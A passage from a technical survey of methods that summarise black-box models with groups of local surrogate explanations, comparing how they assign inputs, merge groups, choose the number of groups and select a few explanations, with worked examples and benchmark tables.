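Each method except MAPLE, which has its own rule, used the rule that worked best for it on validation data. This was the first rule for LIME and the third, which uses group centres, for the others. The procedure is fair, but it means the errors depend on the rule as well as on the explanations. Explain-then-cluster groups inputs by their formulas, and inputs with similar formulas may be scattered widely, so the centre of a group can be a poor guide to which inputs belong to it. Its error of 0.368 on the cars may reflect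 the rule as much as the formulas. The multilevel method of Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, which had an error of 0.212 on the cars, was also tested with group centres, although they use the nearest training input themselves.

Cluster-then-explain is the cleanest comparison because K-means assigns inputs to the nearest centre in both training and testing, and GIME also starts from K-means groups. The drop from 0.157 to 0.127 is roughly the effect of the alternating steps. It is unclear how much of it comes from better regions and how much from better formulas, because Gao and colleagues don't report a test that changes only one of them.

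### Are confident assignments better?

If an assignment rule works, the explanation should be more accurate where the rule is more certain. Gao and colleagues tested this on the newsgroup articles. They counted an article as covered if at least one explanation had a probability above a threshold. They then raised the threshold to reduce coverage to 80%, 60%, 40% and then 20% of the articles.

GIME's fidelity rose steadily as the less certain articles were removed, but the fidelity of some other methods, including MAPLE, did not always rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that the way these methods decide whether an explanation applies is not always reliable, possibly because they don't learn it together with the explanations. The test is a good one because a user could act on the result by ignoring low-probability explanations. However, it covers a single dataset, and 20% of its 358 test articles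 is only about 72.

A high probability also doesn't mean that an input resembles the training data. The probabilities always add up to 1, so they only reflect how well each region matches the input relative to the others. If there are two regions and an input points away from both, with cosines of −0.2 and −0.6, the first region still gets a probability of 0.98 when τ is 10.

### Regions that a reader can check

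A known attribute can sometimes determine a new input's group. Gitman and colleagues also required all claims from the same hospital to share a group, so they could look up a new claim's group by its hospital. This method reached an R² of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the single regression and 0.41 for a random forest that predicted the stays directly. The lookup works only for hospitals in the training data.

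In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) instead learn conditions that a reader can check. Their method, MUSE, produces if-then rules on two levels. The outer condition describes a region, for example people who smoke and do not exercise. The inner rules give the label that f assigns within that region, for example "if aged 50 or over, then depression". To apply the explanation, a reader needs only the person's features and the rules.

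If no rule applies to the new input, MUSE gives the label that f gave most often to the training inputs that no rule covers. If several rules apply, it uses the one that agrees with f most often. MUSE sets this default label and the ranking of rules in advance, so neither depends on f's output on the new input.

MUSE selects its rules from a large pool of candidate conditions. Its objective rewards agreement with f, coverage (here the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies) and short rules, and it penalises overlap between rules. It also penalises using the same feature in an outer condition and in the rules inside it, which keeps the description of a region separate from the description of f's behaviour there. In the experiments, MUSE was limited to 20 rules and five regions. Finding the best set of rules is computationally intractable in general, but the search is guaranteed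 to reach about a fifth of the best possible objective value.

Lakkaraju and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts depression from the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE agreed with the network for about 80% of them with an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20. They mention no held-out data apart from the 5% used for tuning, so the 80% may not measure fidelity on new inputs. Coverage was 95 to 98%, and overlap was 1 to 2%. These figures are less impressive because the tuning procedure stopped when coverage fell below 95% or when more than 5% of the validation inputs matched several rules. They left LIME out of this comparison because it does not specify where each of its local models applies.

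A decision list, a chain of "if, else if, else" rules, has full coverage and no overlap by construction. But each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to check those too. Participants in a study by Lakkaraju and colleagues took an average of 369 seconds per question with decision lists and 160 with MUSE.

Explicit regions can also be combined with linear formulas. *Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) divides the inputs into boxes, each with a minimum and maximum for every feature, and merges boxes in which f behaves similarly. For a heart disease classifier with three features, one region covers people aged 29 to 44 with a cholesterol level between 285 and 364, in which cholesterol has by far the largest weight. The method suits only small sets of features because it computes an explanation at every corner of a box, and a box has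 eight corners with three features but more than a million with 20.

Because the regions are explicit, a reader can also find inputs that none of them cover. For example, a 50-year-old with a cholesterol level of 400 falls outside all four regions that Chowdhury and colleagues list for this classifier.

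## What happens to the score when groups are merged?

Merging groups leaves fewer explanations to read and fewer wrong groups that a new input could be assigned to, but each surrogate then has to cover a more varied set of inputs. The effect on fidelity depends on whether we measure it on the training inputs or on new ones.

### Training error and error on new inputs

Suppose we fit one linear formula to group A and another to group B by ordinary least squares, then replace both with a single linear formula fitted to all the inputs. The total squared error on the training inputs cannot go down, because each group's original formula already had the smallest squared error of any linear formula on that group's inputs.

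This guarantee applies only if the larger groups are unions of the smaller ones. Running K-means for five groups and then again for four redraws the boundaries, so the four new groups may fit better than the original five.

The guarantee also fails for penalised fits such as the Lasso. For example, two groups might each contain the single input 1, where f returns 1, and each have a formula θx with a penalty of |θ|. Each separate fit minimises (1 − θ)² + |θ|, so θ is 0.5 and the two squared errors add up to 0.5. The merged fit minimises 2(1 − θ)² + |θ|, so θ is 0.75 and the total squared error is 0.125. Merging lowers the error because the penalty counts once for both inputs instead of once for each.

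Merging groups can raise or lower the score on new inputs. The |x| example starts with the six constant explanations described earlier, one per training input, whose slopes are all wrong by 1. Merging the inputs with the same sign and refitting gives the formulas −x and x. Merging those two groups gives the flat line at 2.

| Number of explanations | R² on the training inputs | R² on the new inputs |
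|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Going from six explanations to two helps because a fit to more data is less noisy. A simple case shows how similar two groups must be for this to pay off. Each group has n observations that scatter around its own level, a or b, with variance σ², and its surrogate is the mean of those observations. The expected squared error of a separate mean is σ²/n. The merged mean has a variance of only σ²/(2n), but it estimates the midpoint between a and b, which adds (a − b)²/4 to the error. Merging therefore helps only if

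|a − b| < σ · √(2/n)

With σ = 1, two groups of 8 should merge if their levels differ by less than 0.5, but two groups of 200 should merge only if they differ by less than 0.1. More data per group therefore justifies more groups. Even if the output of f contains no noise, a surrogate based on a few random variants of an input still depends on which variants were drawn.

Merging also removes assignment mistakes. In the hospital data of Gitman and colleagues, replacing the eight regressions with one would have raised the usable R² from 0.09 to 0.30.

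### How MAME builds its tree

MAME (model agnostic multilevel explanations), the tree-building method of Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, merges local explanations gradually. It gives every training input xᵢ its own vector of weights θᵢ and minimises

Σᵢ Σ_z ψ(xᵢ, z) · (f(z) − θᵢᵀz)² + Σᵢ αᵢ‖θᵢ‖₁ + β Σᵢ﹤ⱼ wᵢⱼ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖₂

The first term is the weighted error that LIME also uses, summed over perturbed neighbours z of each input. The second adds up the absolute weights, which keeps the formulas short. The third is a fusion penalty that grows with the distance between the formulas of each pair of inputs whose link weight wᵢⱼ is above 0.

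The tree grows from the leaves to the root:

1. With β at 0, the fusion penalty disappears and every input has its own LIME explanation. These are the leaves.
2. MAME raises β by 1% at a time. The formulas of linked inputs move closer together, and when two of them are practically equal, MAME joins their groups.
3. This continues until all the inputs share one formula, the root.
4. MAME then returns to every group in the tree and fits a new formula to the neighbours of all its members, using the Lasso and no fusion penalty.

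An example with two inputs and one weight for each shows why formulas become exactly equal. If the best separate slopes are 1 and 2, the objective is (θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 2)² + β|θ₁ − θ₂|. The slopes are then 1 + β/2 and 2 − β/2 until β reaches 1, where both are 1.5. If the penalty used the squared difference instead, the slopes would get closer as β increased but never become equal. At β = 0.5 the slopes are 1.25 and 1.75, so neither is the best for its input. Refitting in step 4 removes this distortion, but the refitting uses the Lasso, so the guarantee about training error does not strictly apply to MAME.

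Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues argue that the distance between the formulas of two linked inputs never grows as β rises. Their proof sketch supports this for the sum of all the penalised distances, but not for each pair. MAME still produces a tree, because it never splits a group once it has formed one.

The choice of links matters a great deal because MAME joins groups only along them. For the benchmarks, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues sorted the training inputs by f's output and linked each one to its neighbours in that list, reasoning that similar outputs should have similar explanations. A conference reviewer objected that a classifier can reach the same output for very different reasons, and would have preferred links between similar inputs. The |x| example supports the objection. Sorted by output, its training inputs come in pairs with opposite signs: −1 and 1, −2 and 2, −3 and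 3. MAME therefore cannot put all the negative inputs in one group and all the positive ones in another. Even with the best order within each pair, it needs at least four groups to keep the signs apart.

Sorting by output can still work well on real data. In *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) fit a separate linear formula for each new input, giving more weight to training examples for which a black-box model predicts a similar outcome. They argue that distance in a single dimension stays meaningful however many features there are, and that features' effects often vary with the level of the outcome. On the car data, the number of cylinders helps to predict mileage among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient, yet a single Lasso formula for all the cars gives it a weight of 0. The local formulas had a squared error of 5.59 on the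 true mileages, compared with 10.81 for the single formula and 5.25 for the black box. These errors measure accuracy rather than fidelity, but they show how much detail merging all the groups can lose.

### MAME's benchmark results

The benchmarks compare MAME with two other methods. Two Step also builds a tree with a fusion penalty, but it starts from finished LIME explanations and keeps its weights close to theirs, without using f's outputs again. Its explanation for a group is the median of the members' formulas. SP-LIME selects some of the local explanations without merging them.

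The table gives the average R² on new inputs. HELOC contains credit applications, Waveform contains artificial wave measurements, and ATIS contains questions from airline customers. In the bracketed figures for SP-LIME, every negative R² is replaced by 0. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues use these figures in their main comparison.

| Data and model | SP-LIME | Two Step | MAME |
|---|---|---|---|
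| Cars, random forest | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Retention, random forest | −0.03 (0.22) | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| HELOC, random forest | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Waveform, random forest | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| ATIS, random forest | 0.35 (0.50) | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Cars, neural network | 0.68 (0.75) | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Retention, neural network | −0.03 (0.25) | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| HELOC, neural network | 0.16 (0.19) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
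| Waveform, neural network | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| ATIS, neural network | 0.25 (0.43) | 0.63 | 0.67 |

MAME is best in five of the ten cases and second in the other five. Unlike either competitor, it never does badly. Its clearest losses are to SP-LIME on HELOC and Waveform with a random forest. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that a varied selection of local explanations is enough when all the features are numerical and the model is fairly simple.

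The local explanations in these tests were probably quite noisy, because each used only ten perturbed neighbours to choose and fit five features. Merging can therefore help more here than it would with the several thousand neighbours that LIME normally uses.

The main result is that MAME improves on SP-LIME by 27% for random forests and 34% for neural networks, and on Two Step by 14% and 10%. These figures average percentage changes, which gives a lot of weight to cases where the competitor's score is low. For example, on the retention data with a random forest, going from 0.22 to 0.48 counts as a 118% improvement. Without that dataset, the advantage over SP-LIME for random forests would be about 5% instead of 27%. Replacing negative values with 0 favours SP-LIME, so it does not exaggerate MAME's lead.

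Averaging over all levels of the tree is a more serious problem. In the |x| example, the average R² over six, two and one explanations is 0.5, but none of the three has that score, and two explanations have a perfect R² of 1. For SP-LIME, the average covers every number of explanations from 1 to the number of training inputs. With about 960 training inputs, as in the retention data, only about 1% of the average comes from sets of ten or fewer, which are the only ones most people would read. Small sets can get much more weight in a MAME tree. The tree for the pump data had 426 levels, and the last 47 had four groups or fewer.

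An earlier version of the paper is more informative here because Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues plotted R² against the number of groups. For neural networks, MAME had a higher R² than both competitors with few groups on the four classification datasets, and about the same R² as Two Step on the car data. For random forests, it had a higher R² with few groups on ATIS and the retention data, but results were mixed on the other three datasets. However, these curves come from a single random split of the data, while most of the later averages come from five-fold cross-validation.

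The two tree methods differ less on other measures. MAME's infidelity was on average 2% lower than Two Step's for random forests and 8% lower for neural networks. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues also added up the sizes of the weights over all inputs and levels, then correlated the totals with the random forests' own feature importances. The correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 for MAME and from 0.65 to 0.95 for Two Step. This comparison comes closer to testing faithfulness than R² does, but a sum over the whole tree cannot show whether any particular group has the right weights.

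In tests by Gao and colleagues, MAME did worse than GIME. Its error was 0.356 on the wine data, compared with 0.236 for GIME, and 0.493 on the crime data, compared with 0.240. It also ran out of memory on all three text datasets. The higher error may be partly due to using group centres to assign new inputs, since groups formed by sorting on f's output can contain inputs with very different features.

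### Does fidelity have to fall as groups grow?

Another reviewer asked whether every method of this kind must lose fidelity as each explanation covers more inputs. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues answered that this does not always happen, because nearby training inputs may be more realistic than random perturbations of a single input. The reviewer is right about training error, apart from the exceptions above, and also about new inputs once the groups are too large for a single formula to fit. With smaller groups, a formula that has to hold near several real inputs may well generalise better than one based on ten variants of a single input.

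Gao and colleagues observed both effects when they varied the number of explanations, K, from 5 to 25 on the newsgroup articles. GIME's fidelity rose at first, then slowly fell once K exceeded 15. They conclude that both too many and too few explanations can hurt generalized fidelity. Because GIME learns new groups for each K, the experiment compares separate explanations, and the groups at K = 15 are not formed by merging those at K = 25.

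The decline beyond K = 15 has at least two plausible causes. With 1,079 training articles, the average group shrinks from 216 articles at K = 5 to 43 at K = 25, so the formulas probably become noisier. Having more regions also creates more chances to assign an article to the wrong one. Gao and colleagues do not separate these causes. A further test could keep the 25 regions fixed and refit their formulas with many more perturbed neighbours. A clear recovery in fidelity would point to noisy formulas, while no change would make wrong assignment the more likely cause.

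The peak at 15 is also specific to this dataset. Adding groups helps more when f's behaviour varies more between inputs, and hurts more when there is less data to fit each formula.

### Larger regions and longer formulas

Merging groups doesn't have to reduce fidelity if the merged formula can be more complex. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off between fidelity, complexity and coverage. Coverage here means the size of the region that a surrogate has to describe, not the share of inputs that have an explanation. For a region of a given size, the best combinations of fidelity and complexity form a Pareto frontier, along which neither can improve without making the other worse. In a smaller region, a surrogate can achieve higher fidelity with the same number of features, or the same fidelity with fewer.

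Poyiadzi and colleagues demonstrate this by drawing circles of different radii around one input, sampling 2,000 points inside each and fitting a surrogate to f's outputs there. When f was a neural network separating two interlocking half-moons, a logistic regression surrogate became more accurate as the circle shrank, until the improvement levelled off. One of its two weights was positive in the largest circle but negative in the smaller ones. A merged explanation can therefore predict less accurately and reverse the apparent direction of a feature's effect. When they fitted 500 surrogates per radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, accuracy again tended to fall as the radius grew.

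Decision trees that could grow as deep as necessary stayed accurate in large regions but needed more branches there. On medical data from diabetes patients, smaller regions generally allowed higher accuracy with no more features. These are small demonstrations, mostly with two features, but the pattern is what one would expect for any f that is smoother within small regions than across large ones.

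The trade-off makes it harder to compare different numbers of groups. Gao and colleagues allow 50 words in each formula, so five explanations contain 250 word weights and 25 explanations contain 1,250. Part of any drop in score at K = 5 may therefore come from having fewer weights rather than from merging. Keeping the total constant would mean allowing 250 words in each of the five formulas, which would make them harder to read.

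Formulas can also be merged only in part. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) does this one feature at a time. Each prediction adds up one curve per feature, and a feature has several curves to choose from only if its effect depends on other features. For bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off, while humidity has the same curve throughout. With ten features and at most four curves each, a reader has at most 40 curves to look at, but these can combine into up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) formulas. Fitting each formula separately would leave most of them with too little data. The model makes its own predictions rather than explaining a black box, but the same sharing of curves could work for group explanations.

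### Choosing the number of groups

Training scores are a poor guide to the number of groups, because splitting a group never lowers them when the fits are unpenalised. Several methods still use them, usually with an additional limit. For example, the model with shared curves accepts a new set of regions only if the regions raise the training R² against a black-box reference model by at least 0.01. The model's predictive accuracy is then tested separately on held-out data.

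*GLEAMS* (2024) starts with one region and keeps splitting it until each part either has a linear formula with an R² above 0.95 or contains fewer than d + 1 points (20 if d is large), where d is the number of features. With seven features, the limit is eight points, and a formula with seven weights and an intercept can normally fit eight points exactly, whatever the black-box model outputs. A high R² on those same points would therefore not be evidence of fidelity.

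*Interpreting a Model*, part of the documentation for the commercial software Driverless AI, describes K-LIME, a method that groups the data with K-means. K-LIME chooses the number of groups that gives the highest R² between the local formulas and the model's predictions. On training data, this criterion would tend to favour the largest number available. However, K-LIME uses the global formula for groups with fewer than 20 rows, which avoids very noisy fits in the smallest groups.

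*SAILS* (2026) shows how uninformative a training score can be. It fits smooth surrogates to the local effects of features. Their average R² was at least 0.999 in every setting, including where the surrogates had the wrong form for the model's interactions. *SAILS* acknowledges that scores on the fitted data cannot detect overfitting.

The safest procedure uses three sets of inputs: one to form the groups and fit their surrogates, one to choose K, and one to measure the final score. Choosing K on the test inputs inflates the final score. Suppose 20 different values of K all have a true R² of 0.60, and their test scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would be about 0.64 on average. Scores on the same test inputs tend to rise and fall together, so the real bias is usually smaller. Gao and colleagues avoided this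 problem in their main newsgroup results by using K = 10, although their sweep peaked at a higher K.

When several values of K score almost equally well on the second set, the smallest is usually the best choice for an explanation. A common statistical rule is to choose the simplest option whose score is within one standard error of the best.

A single score for the chosen K still leaves out much of what a reader needs. *ExplainReduce* plots its scores against the number of explanations, though it selects explanations instead of merging them. For merged groups, a good plot would include:

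- R² at each K on the same held-out inputs, starting with one global surrogate and leaving negative values as they are
- R² on the training inputs, since a widening gap between the two curves points to noisy formulas or wrong assignments
- the number of features per formula and the assignment rule, both of which should stay the same along a curve
- the variation between repeated splits of the data

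Burger compares each surrogate with its reference predictor on the same held-out inputs. Using the same inputs for every value of K likewise makes the scores comparable. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends also reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit and marking the regions where local and global surrogates disagree. On the car data, comparing local and global surrogates would highlight the number of cylinders.

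## Can a handful of explanations stand in for hundreds?

Merging produces a new formula for every group. Another way to shorten a long list of local explanations is to keep a few unchanged and discard the rest. This needs no refitting, and each explanation the reader sees is one that a local method produced for a real input. However, if no local explanation describes some region well, no selection of them will describe it well either.

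### Choosing explanations by their features

Submodular pick, the selection step in SP-LIME, starts from a table W with a row for each explained input and a column for each feature. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of input i. Ribeiro and colleagues define the importance of a feature as

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

and score a set of explanations by adding up the importance of every feature that appears in at least one of them. Each feature counts only once, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. The method adds explanations one at a time, always taking the one that raises the score most, until it reaches the reader's budget.

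This score rewards important and varied features but doesn't measure how well the explanations predict f. In the |x| example, the six local explanations all use only the feature x, three with a weight of −1 and three with a weight of 1. Every absolute weight is 1, so the first pick reaches the full score and later picks add nothing. With a budget of two, the correct pair, whose R² can reach 1, therefore scores the same as two copies of g(x) = x, whose R² is −5.5. This may be another reason for SP-LIME's negative scores in the MAME benchmarks.

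Submodular pick does better at the job it was designed for. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user choosing between two random forests with almost the same validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. They had added ten artificial features that were related to the class only in the training and validation data, and the simulated user distrusted any that appeared in an explanation. Across 800 runs, submodular pick led the user to the better forest more often than random selection did, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. Showing many different features is a good way to expose bad ones, which is a different aim from predicting f.

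### Choosing explanations by their errors

*ExplainReduce* selects explanations by how well they predict f. It starts with m local explanations (500 by default) and computes a loss matrix in which Lᵢⱼ is the loss of explanation i on input j. The loss is squared error for regression and squared Hellinger distance for classification. Each row shows how well one explanation performs on every input, including those it was not made for. This is useful because many inputs have several explanations that fit about equally well, and some explanations fit many inputs.

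Coverage here is the share of inputs for which at least one selected explanation has a loss of at most ε, the tolerance. With a budget of k explanations, *ExplainReduce* sets three alternative problems:

- Maximum coverage: find the k explanations with the highest coverage.
- Minimum loss: take the smallest loss on each input among the selected explanations, and find the k explanations that make the average of these losses lowest.
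- Balanced: maximise λ · coverage + (1 − λ) · (the share of a baseline loss that the selection removes), where λ is 0.5 by default.

The default tolerance is the 30th percentile of the black-box model's training losses, so it is stricter when the model is more accurate. A coverage of 80% therefore doesn't mean the same thing for two different models.

### A greedy selection by hand

Suppose that four explanations have the following losses on six inputs, and that ε is 1:

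| Explanation | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Average loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4.50 | 50% |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 50% |
| C | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.67 | 67% |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0% |

A greedy algorithm picks the best single explanation, then repeatedly adds the one that improves the set most. With a budget of two and coverage as the goal, it starts with C, which covers four inputs. A would add input 1, B would add input 6, and D would add nothing. A and B are tied, so suppose it takes A.

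When the goal is to minimize loss, the algorithm picks D first. Adding A or B next lowers the average loss to 1, while adding C lowers it only to 1.33, so the algorithm can again pick A.

| Selection | Average loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| C and A (greedy, coverage) | 1.33 | 83% |
| D and A (greedy, loss) | 1.00 | 50% |
| A and B (best possible) | 0 | 100% |

The two measures rank the two greedy selections differently. Coverage treats the loss of 6 on the last input like any other miss. D does well on average loss because it is close on every input, although it is never within the tolerance. If the baseline loss is 9 on every input, the balanced algorithm also chooses C and A.

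### What the greedy guarantee covers

The greedy algorithm misses the best pair in both cases, but trying every combination is rarely practical. There are about 255 billion ways to choose five explanations from 500, and the greedy algorithm compares only 2,490 candidates.

Its guarantee follows from diminishing returns, the property that "submodular" refers to. An explanation never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller part of that set, because the others may already handle the same inputs. Suppose the best set of k explanations is ahead of the current selection by some amount. Adding all k of its members would close this gap, so at least one of them must close a k-th of it, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After k picks, the algorithm has therefore achieved at least

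1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the best possible gain. This is 75% for two explanations and 67% for five, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

Submodular pick has the same guarantee, but it covers the importance of the features shown, not fidelity. For minimum loss, the guarantee covers how much the loss falls from a baseline, rather than the loss that remains. In the example, with a baseline of 9, the greedy selection achieves 8/9 (89%) of the best possible reduction but still leaves an average loss of 1, while the best pair leaves none. With a baseline of 100, the same selection would achieve 99% of the best reduction without being a better explanation.

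In practice, the greedy algorithm does much better than its guarantee. *ExplainReduce* compared it with the exact optimum on four datasets, choosing five from 100 LIME explanations. Greedy coverage averaged 97 to 99% of the optimum. Greedy training loss averaged between 1.25 and 2.08 times the minimum, but on test inputs the ratio was at most about 1.2. Part of the exact solution's advantage therefore came from fitting the particular training inputs.

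### Five explanations against 500

The main experiments in *ExplainReduce* cover twelve datasets, six for regression and six for classification, ranging from about 2,000 used vehicles to 266,000 simulated particle jets. The black-box models include neural networks, random forests and support vector regression. The local explanations come from LIME and three other methods:

- Kernel SHAP, which is similar to LIME but takes its weighting of the variants from game theory
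- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient of f over random points near an input
- SLISEMAP, which fits all the local formulas together without creating artificial inputs

On most of the datasets, about five explanations had a test error close to or below that of the full set, and adding more changed little. The minimum-loss and balanced algorithms had lower errors than the maximum-coverage algorithm. The balanced algorithm also nearly matched the highest coverage, which makes it the best general choice of the three.

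On the training inputs, each greedy pick reduces the loss by no more than the one before, so a plateau is likely. These diminishing returns don't explain how five explanations can beat 500. That can't happen if every input gets its best-fitting explanation, because the 500 include the five.

A handful of explanations can stand in for hundreds on test inputs, where each input takes the explanation of its nearest training input. A local explanation may fit its own input well but fail on inputs close to it, whereas selecting a small set favours formulas that are accurate on many inputs. With fewer distinct formulas, the nearest training input is also more likely to have the right one for the test input. Merging small, noisy groups can help for similar reasons.

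The initial explanations don't need to cover every training input. When *ExplainReduce* drew random subsets of the local explanations and chose five from each, the test error soon levelled off as the subsets grew. Varying the tolerance between the 10th and 50th percentiles of the model's training losses also made little difference to the balanced algorithm's test error with six explanations.

This shows that a small set of explanations can replace a large one, but neither is necessarily good. Five explanations can match 500 simply because the 500 predict new inputs badly.

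### Recovering four known formulas

In the test with four clusters of data, the correct formulas are known, so the explanations can be compared with them as well as measured for error. *ExplainReduce* generated SmoothGrad explanations and reduced them with the maximum-coverage algorithm. The selected formulas had weights close to those of the four formulas that generated the data.

This is better evidence than a low error, because formulas with the wrong weights could still predict the outputs well. However, the known formulas describe how the data arose, and they describe a black-box model only if it learned the same relationships. The test also provides little evidence about models whose behaviour changes gradually, because no set of four formulas is correct for them.

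For the particle jets, where the task was to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets, the explanations could be checked only against existing knowledge. *ExplainReduce* reduced 500 explanations of a random forest to four, whose weights agreed with particle physics. For example, wider jets counted as more gluon-like. By Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction, this makes the explanations plausible but not necessarily faithful, because the random forest could reach the same outputs in a way physicists would not recognise.

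### Lower error but less coverage

The census dataset, Adult, gave the most puzzling result. A single linear model had a lower test error than the full sets of local explanations, but it covered only about 60% of the inputs, fewer than the local explanations did.

Coverage and test error differ in how they match explanations to inputs, as well as in how they treat large errors. *ExplainReduce* computes coverage on the training inputs and counts an input as covered if any explanation in the set fits it. The test error depends on the explanation supplied by the nearest training input. This difference doesn't affect a single global model, but a set of local explanations can do much worse when explanations are assigned by nearest training input instead of best fit.

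The small loss matrix shows how this can happen. A and B together have no training loss and full coverage. Suppose that on new inputs their loss is again 0 when the assignment is right and 9 when it is wrong, and that a quarter of assignments are wrong. Their average loss is then 2.25. D needs no assignment, so its loss stays at 2, which is lower even though D covers nothing. The average losses are equal when 2/9 of assignments, or about 22%, are wrong.

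Coverage also rises with the number of explanations, even if nobody can tell which one to use. If five explanations are each within the tolerance on an independent 30% of the inputs, together they cover 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But an explanation chosen at random would be accurate enough only 30% of the time, so a single explanation that covers 60% would be more useful.

*ExplainReduce* interprets the Adult result as meaning that more test inputs can be matched with an accurate local explanation. In practice, this is true only if the assignment rule finds that explanation. A more useful measure for new inputs would be the share whose assigned explanation is within the tolerance. In the example, this would be 75% for A and B, compared with 0% for D. It is an open question whether the local explanations or the linear model would score higher on Adult by this measure.

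### Maximising coverage with a minimum fidelity

*Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) chooses local explanations with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Each explanation applies within a fixed radius of its input. The program maximises the number of inputs covered by at least one selected explanation, subject to a budget and a minimum fidelity φ, measured as label agreement. Every selected explanation must reach φ within its own region, which matters for inputs where a good average would hide poor fidelity.

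In this method, an explanation covers an input if it applies to that input, whether or not it is accurate there. With φ at 0.9, an explanation can cover ten inputs and be wrong about one of them.

Commercial software can solve the program exactly, but the program is more lenient than Li and colleagues' definition of fidelity. For each explanation and input, a yes-or-no variable records whether the explanation counts as covering the input. The constraints set this variable to "no" outside the radius but don't force it to be "yes" inside, so the solver can leave out inputs that an explanation gets wrong. An explanation that is right about six of the ten inputs in its region should fail a 90% fidelity minimum, but it passes if the solver counts only those six. On new inputs, nobody could make the same exclusions without knowing f's output.

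Li and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that sorted participants in a Parkinson's study into five classes: four patterns of disease progression and one for healthy people. With φ at 0.9, the selected explanations matched the forest's outputs about 90% of the time but covered only 40 to 50% of the data. Decision trees fitted to the forest's outputs matched them about 70% of the time and covered all the data.

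These results are hard to compare. At 45% coverage, 90% agreement means correct predictions for about 41% of all participants. To reach 70% overall, a fallback explanation would have to be right for 54% of the others. The trees may do better than 70% on the participants that the local explanations cover, if those are the easy cases. When the task was only to distinguish people with Parkinson's from healthy ones, the method did not beat the trees on either measure. It had higher coverage than submodular pick at every budget.

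### Merging rules

GLocalX, which Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, introduced, shortens a list of local if-then rules by merging them and then discarding the weakest:

1. Rank the pairs of rule sets by the overlap between the records they apply to. At the start, each set contains one local rule.
2. Try to merge the most similar pair. Where rules predict the same outcome, a "join" broadens them. For example, "aged 50 or over and an office clerk: deny" and "aged 40 or over: deny" become "aged 40 or over: deny". Where rules conflict, a "cut" narrows the one with lower fidelity.
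3. Accept the merge if it doesn't worsen the Bayesian information criterion, a score that here rewards agreement with f and penalises long rules. Otherwise try the next pair.
4. Stop when no merge passes, and keep only the rules with the highest fidelity.

If several of the remaining rules apply to a new record, GLocalX uses the most accurate one, and if none applies, it predicts the majority class. Setzu and colleagues compared the result with the full collection of local rules and with a decision tree of at most four levels, fitted directly to f's outputs. The table shows label agreement on held-out records for four of their eight cases, with the number of rules in brackets:

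| Data and model | All local rules | GLocalX | Shallow tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, neural network | 0.880 (6,838) | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.627 (1,515) | 0.759 (3) | 0.780 (30) |
| Reoffending, random forest | 0.658 (1,515) | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) |
| Financial fraud, random forest | 0.794 (2,013) | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) |

GLocalX had higher agreement than the full collection in all eight cases, so a handful of rules can replace thousands. But it beat the shallow tree in only four, and its advantage over the tree is having fewer rules rather than higher fidelity. Starting from local explanations is therefore not obviously better than fitting a simple global surrogate.

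A short list of rules can still be hard to apply. Some of the six rules for the random forest on the reoffending data give opposite outcomes for a 30-year-old man with five prior offences and a short time in prison. To find the prediction, the reader has to know which rule is more accurate. Three of the six rules are also special cases of others with the same outcome, so they matter only when they outrank a conflicting rule.

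Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025) return to greedy selection in *CFIRE*. Their method finds sets of features that often matter together in local explanations, uses those features to draw boxes around training inputs with the same predicted class, and greedily selects a few boxes that cover the inputs. The boxes are as tight as possible, so the rules don't extend beyond the observed data, but new inputs may fall outside all of them. They tested 50 equally accurate models on each of 14 datasets and found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models. This is a stronger test than explaining one model per dataset, because equally accurate models can differ in how easy they are to explain. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* that CFIRE's rules can still conflict, because rules for different classes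 can apply to the same input.

### Limits and running time

*ExplainReduce* timed four of these methods on the same hardware:

| Method | What it optimises | Main limits | Time to select or merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submodular pick | Importance and variety of the features shown | Ignores prediction error | Seconds |
| *ExplainReduce* | Coverage within a tolerance, average loss, or both | Explanations must make predictions; ignores where the inputs lie | Seconds |
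| Integer program of Li and colleagues | Inputs within reach, with a minimum fidelity | Classification only; needs a radius for each explanation | Hundreds or thousands of seconds |
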